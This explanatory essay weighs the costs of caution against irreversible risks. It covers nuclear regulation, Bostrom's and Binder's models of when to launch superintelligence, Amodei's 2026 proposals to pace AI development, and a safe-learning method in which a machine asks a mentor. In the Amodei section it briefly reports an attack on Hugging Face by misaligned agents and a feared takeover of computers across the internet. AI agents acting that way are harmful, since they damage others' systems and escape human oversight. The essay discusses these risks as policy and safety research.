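Aaronson's main example of harmful caution is nuclear power. Campaigners in the 1970s and 1980s feared meltdowns, radioactive waste and the spread of nuclear weapons, and he has never read of one who had doubts. He thinks they subjected nuclear power to so much bureaucracy and drove up its cost so far that countries burned more fossil fuel and made climate change worse.

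Much of this harm is irreversible, because the extra carbon dioxide will keep the world warmer for many centuries. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution by replacing coal and gas. More reactors would presumably have prevented more deaths. The campaigners were not solely responsible, because reactors also became harder to finance when governments opened electricity markets to competition. Strict regulation is also part of the reason nuclear power has a good safety record.

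The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that both sides of a decision can involve irreversible losses. For example, companies that spend heavily on reducing a danger usually can't recover the money if the danger turns out to be minor. A rule of avoiding anything irreversible can't settle such cases, so people have to compare the size of the losses.

### The cost of delaying superintelligence

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 62 million people die each year, and he thinks an aligned superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and ageing. He considers only the interests of people already alive.

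In his simplest model, these people have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, their death rate falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, launching it raises their life expectancy when:

- (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 97%

The threshold depends on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence extended the average from 40 years to 60, the same formula would give a threshold of 33%.

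Bostrom then assumes that safety improves while people wait. The best delay is then usually less than ten years, and people should launch at once if the risk is already low. They should wait longest when safety improves fairly slowly. If it improves very fast, they soon have little left to gain by waiting longer, and if it hardly improves, waiting achieves little.

He also considers people who value each extra year less the more years they have. With a typical figure from health economics for this effect, the threshold in the simple model falls only from 97% to about 93%. If the value of life rose with the logarithm of the years remaining, as the Kelly rule assumes for money, no risk of immediate death would be acceptable. Alexander's and Bostrom's arguments therefore differ largely in their assumptions about how bad it is to lose everything.

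One reader noticed that, strangely, in the simple model a 96% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to the certain death of 96% of people, provided the survivors live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option appalling. But the surviving 4% could rebuild and try again, whereas extinction is irreversible. The model gives no weight to that difference because it leaves out everyone not yet born.

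The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticises Bostrom for this omission. He adds that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in return for living to 1,000, and that developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. In his introduction to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says he left out the effect on humanity's long-term survival.

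Leaving it out makes a great difference to how long people should wait. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the risk from AI against other threats to humanity's survival. In a model of this kind, another year's delay is worthwhile if:

- yearly fall in AI risk > yearly background risk × (1 − AI risk)

Bostrom's model leads to nearly the same rule, except that the background risk is an individual's chance of dying, about 2.5% a year for someone with 40 years left. If the risk from AI is 10%, people should wait only while each year of safety work reduces that risk by more than about 2 percentage points. But if the only background risk that counts is extinction, at 0.1% a year, they should wait even if each year of work reduces the risk from AI by as little as 0.1 points.

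Even under a rule that gives this much weight to the future, Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. People who cared mainly about their own survival would accept a higher risk.

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. If governments paused too early and nothing happened, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered. Development might move into secret military projects or to less careful countries. Computer hardware would keep improving, so AI might advance dangerously fast once the pause ended. Enforcing the pause might require oppressive surveillance, and a temporary pause might become a permanent ban.

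These dangers are real, but people could still change course after most of them. A later government could lift a ban, though it could not help those who had died waiting for a cure.

### "An extra year or two"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

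Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment. He did not want them to stop training models. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development, with help from their governments.
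3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, and find ways to check that everyone complies.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies needed to slow down and promised to match the first step. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan, and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while it called for restraint.

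Governments were less receptive. According to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei had given China some reason for suspicion. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China so that it could not overtake the United States during a slowdown.

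Other critics thought he was asking for too little. In July the AI Futures Project, a research group, had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Eli Lifland, a member of the group, says making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks such a slowdown would probably require an international agreement.

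In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable" and proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic promised to try a 14-day wait, which Lifland estimates would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if developers kept to it throughout.

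Lifland's estimates come from his group's own model and are very uncertain, but they suggest that the waiting period alone would gain much less time than the year or two Amodei had hoped for. A regulator could extend the period, and Amodei also proposed other limits. The larger disagreement between Lifland and Amodei is about how much alignment work remains. An extra year is very valuable if alignment is nearly solved, but might make little difference if researchers need another twenty years.

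### Learning when some errors are irreparable

Researchers who design learning machines face a small version of the same problem. Most methods with a mathematical guarantee have the machine try every kind of action, on the assumption that it can recover from any mistake. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

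In a choice called "Heaven or Hell", one action brings high rewards forever and the other brings low rewards forever. A machine can't tell which is which without trying one, and it can't switch afterward. No method can guarantee a good result here without some further assumption.

Plaut and colleagues assume that the machine can ask a mentor, such as a human surgeon overseeing a surgical robot. Their method works as follows:

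1. The machine works out what it would normally do in its current situation.
2. It checks whether the mentor has already shown it that action in a similar situation.
3. If so, it goes ahead. If not, it asks the mentor and copies the answer.

It also occasionally queries the mentor at random, to improve its normal choices. The researchers proved that as the number of steps grows, the machine's average reward per step approaches or exceeds the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it has to query the mentor falls towards zero. So the machine can become almost independent without first trying the actions that would ruin it.

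The proof assumes that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. It also requires the machine to recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues call a major unsolved problem.

The machine may also have to ask for help very often. If *n* numbers describe each situation, the guaranteed limit on the share of *T* steps that need the mentor shrinks roughly in proportion to:

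- *T*^(−1/(2*n* + 2))

Over a million steps, and ignoring constant factors, that is about 3% when *n* is 1, 53% when *n* is 10 and 93% when *n* is 100. Real situations usually need many more numbers, so the researchers say the method is not ready for practical use. They expect that giving the machine some examples at the start could considerably reduce the number of questions.

The guarantee also depends on how good the mentor is. A surgical robot can ask a surgeon who has done the operation many times, but nobody has experience of launching a superintelligence. Plaut and colleagues' current model does not cover how a machine could learn caution without a mentor, from mistakes that are bad but not catastrophic, though they hope to study this. For example, a person who recovers from serious food poisoning may be more careful about food afterwards.
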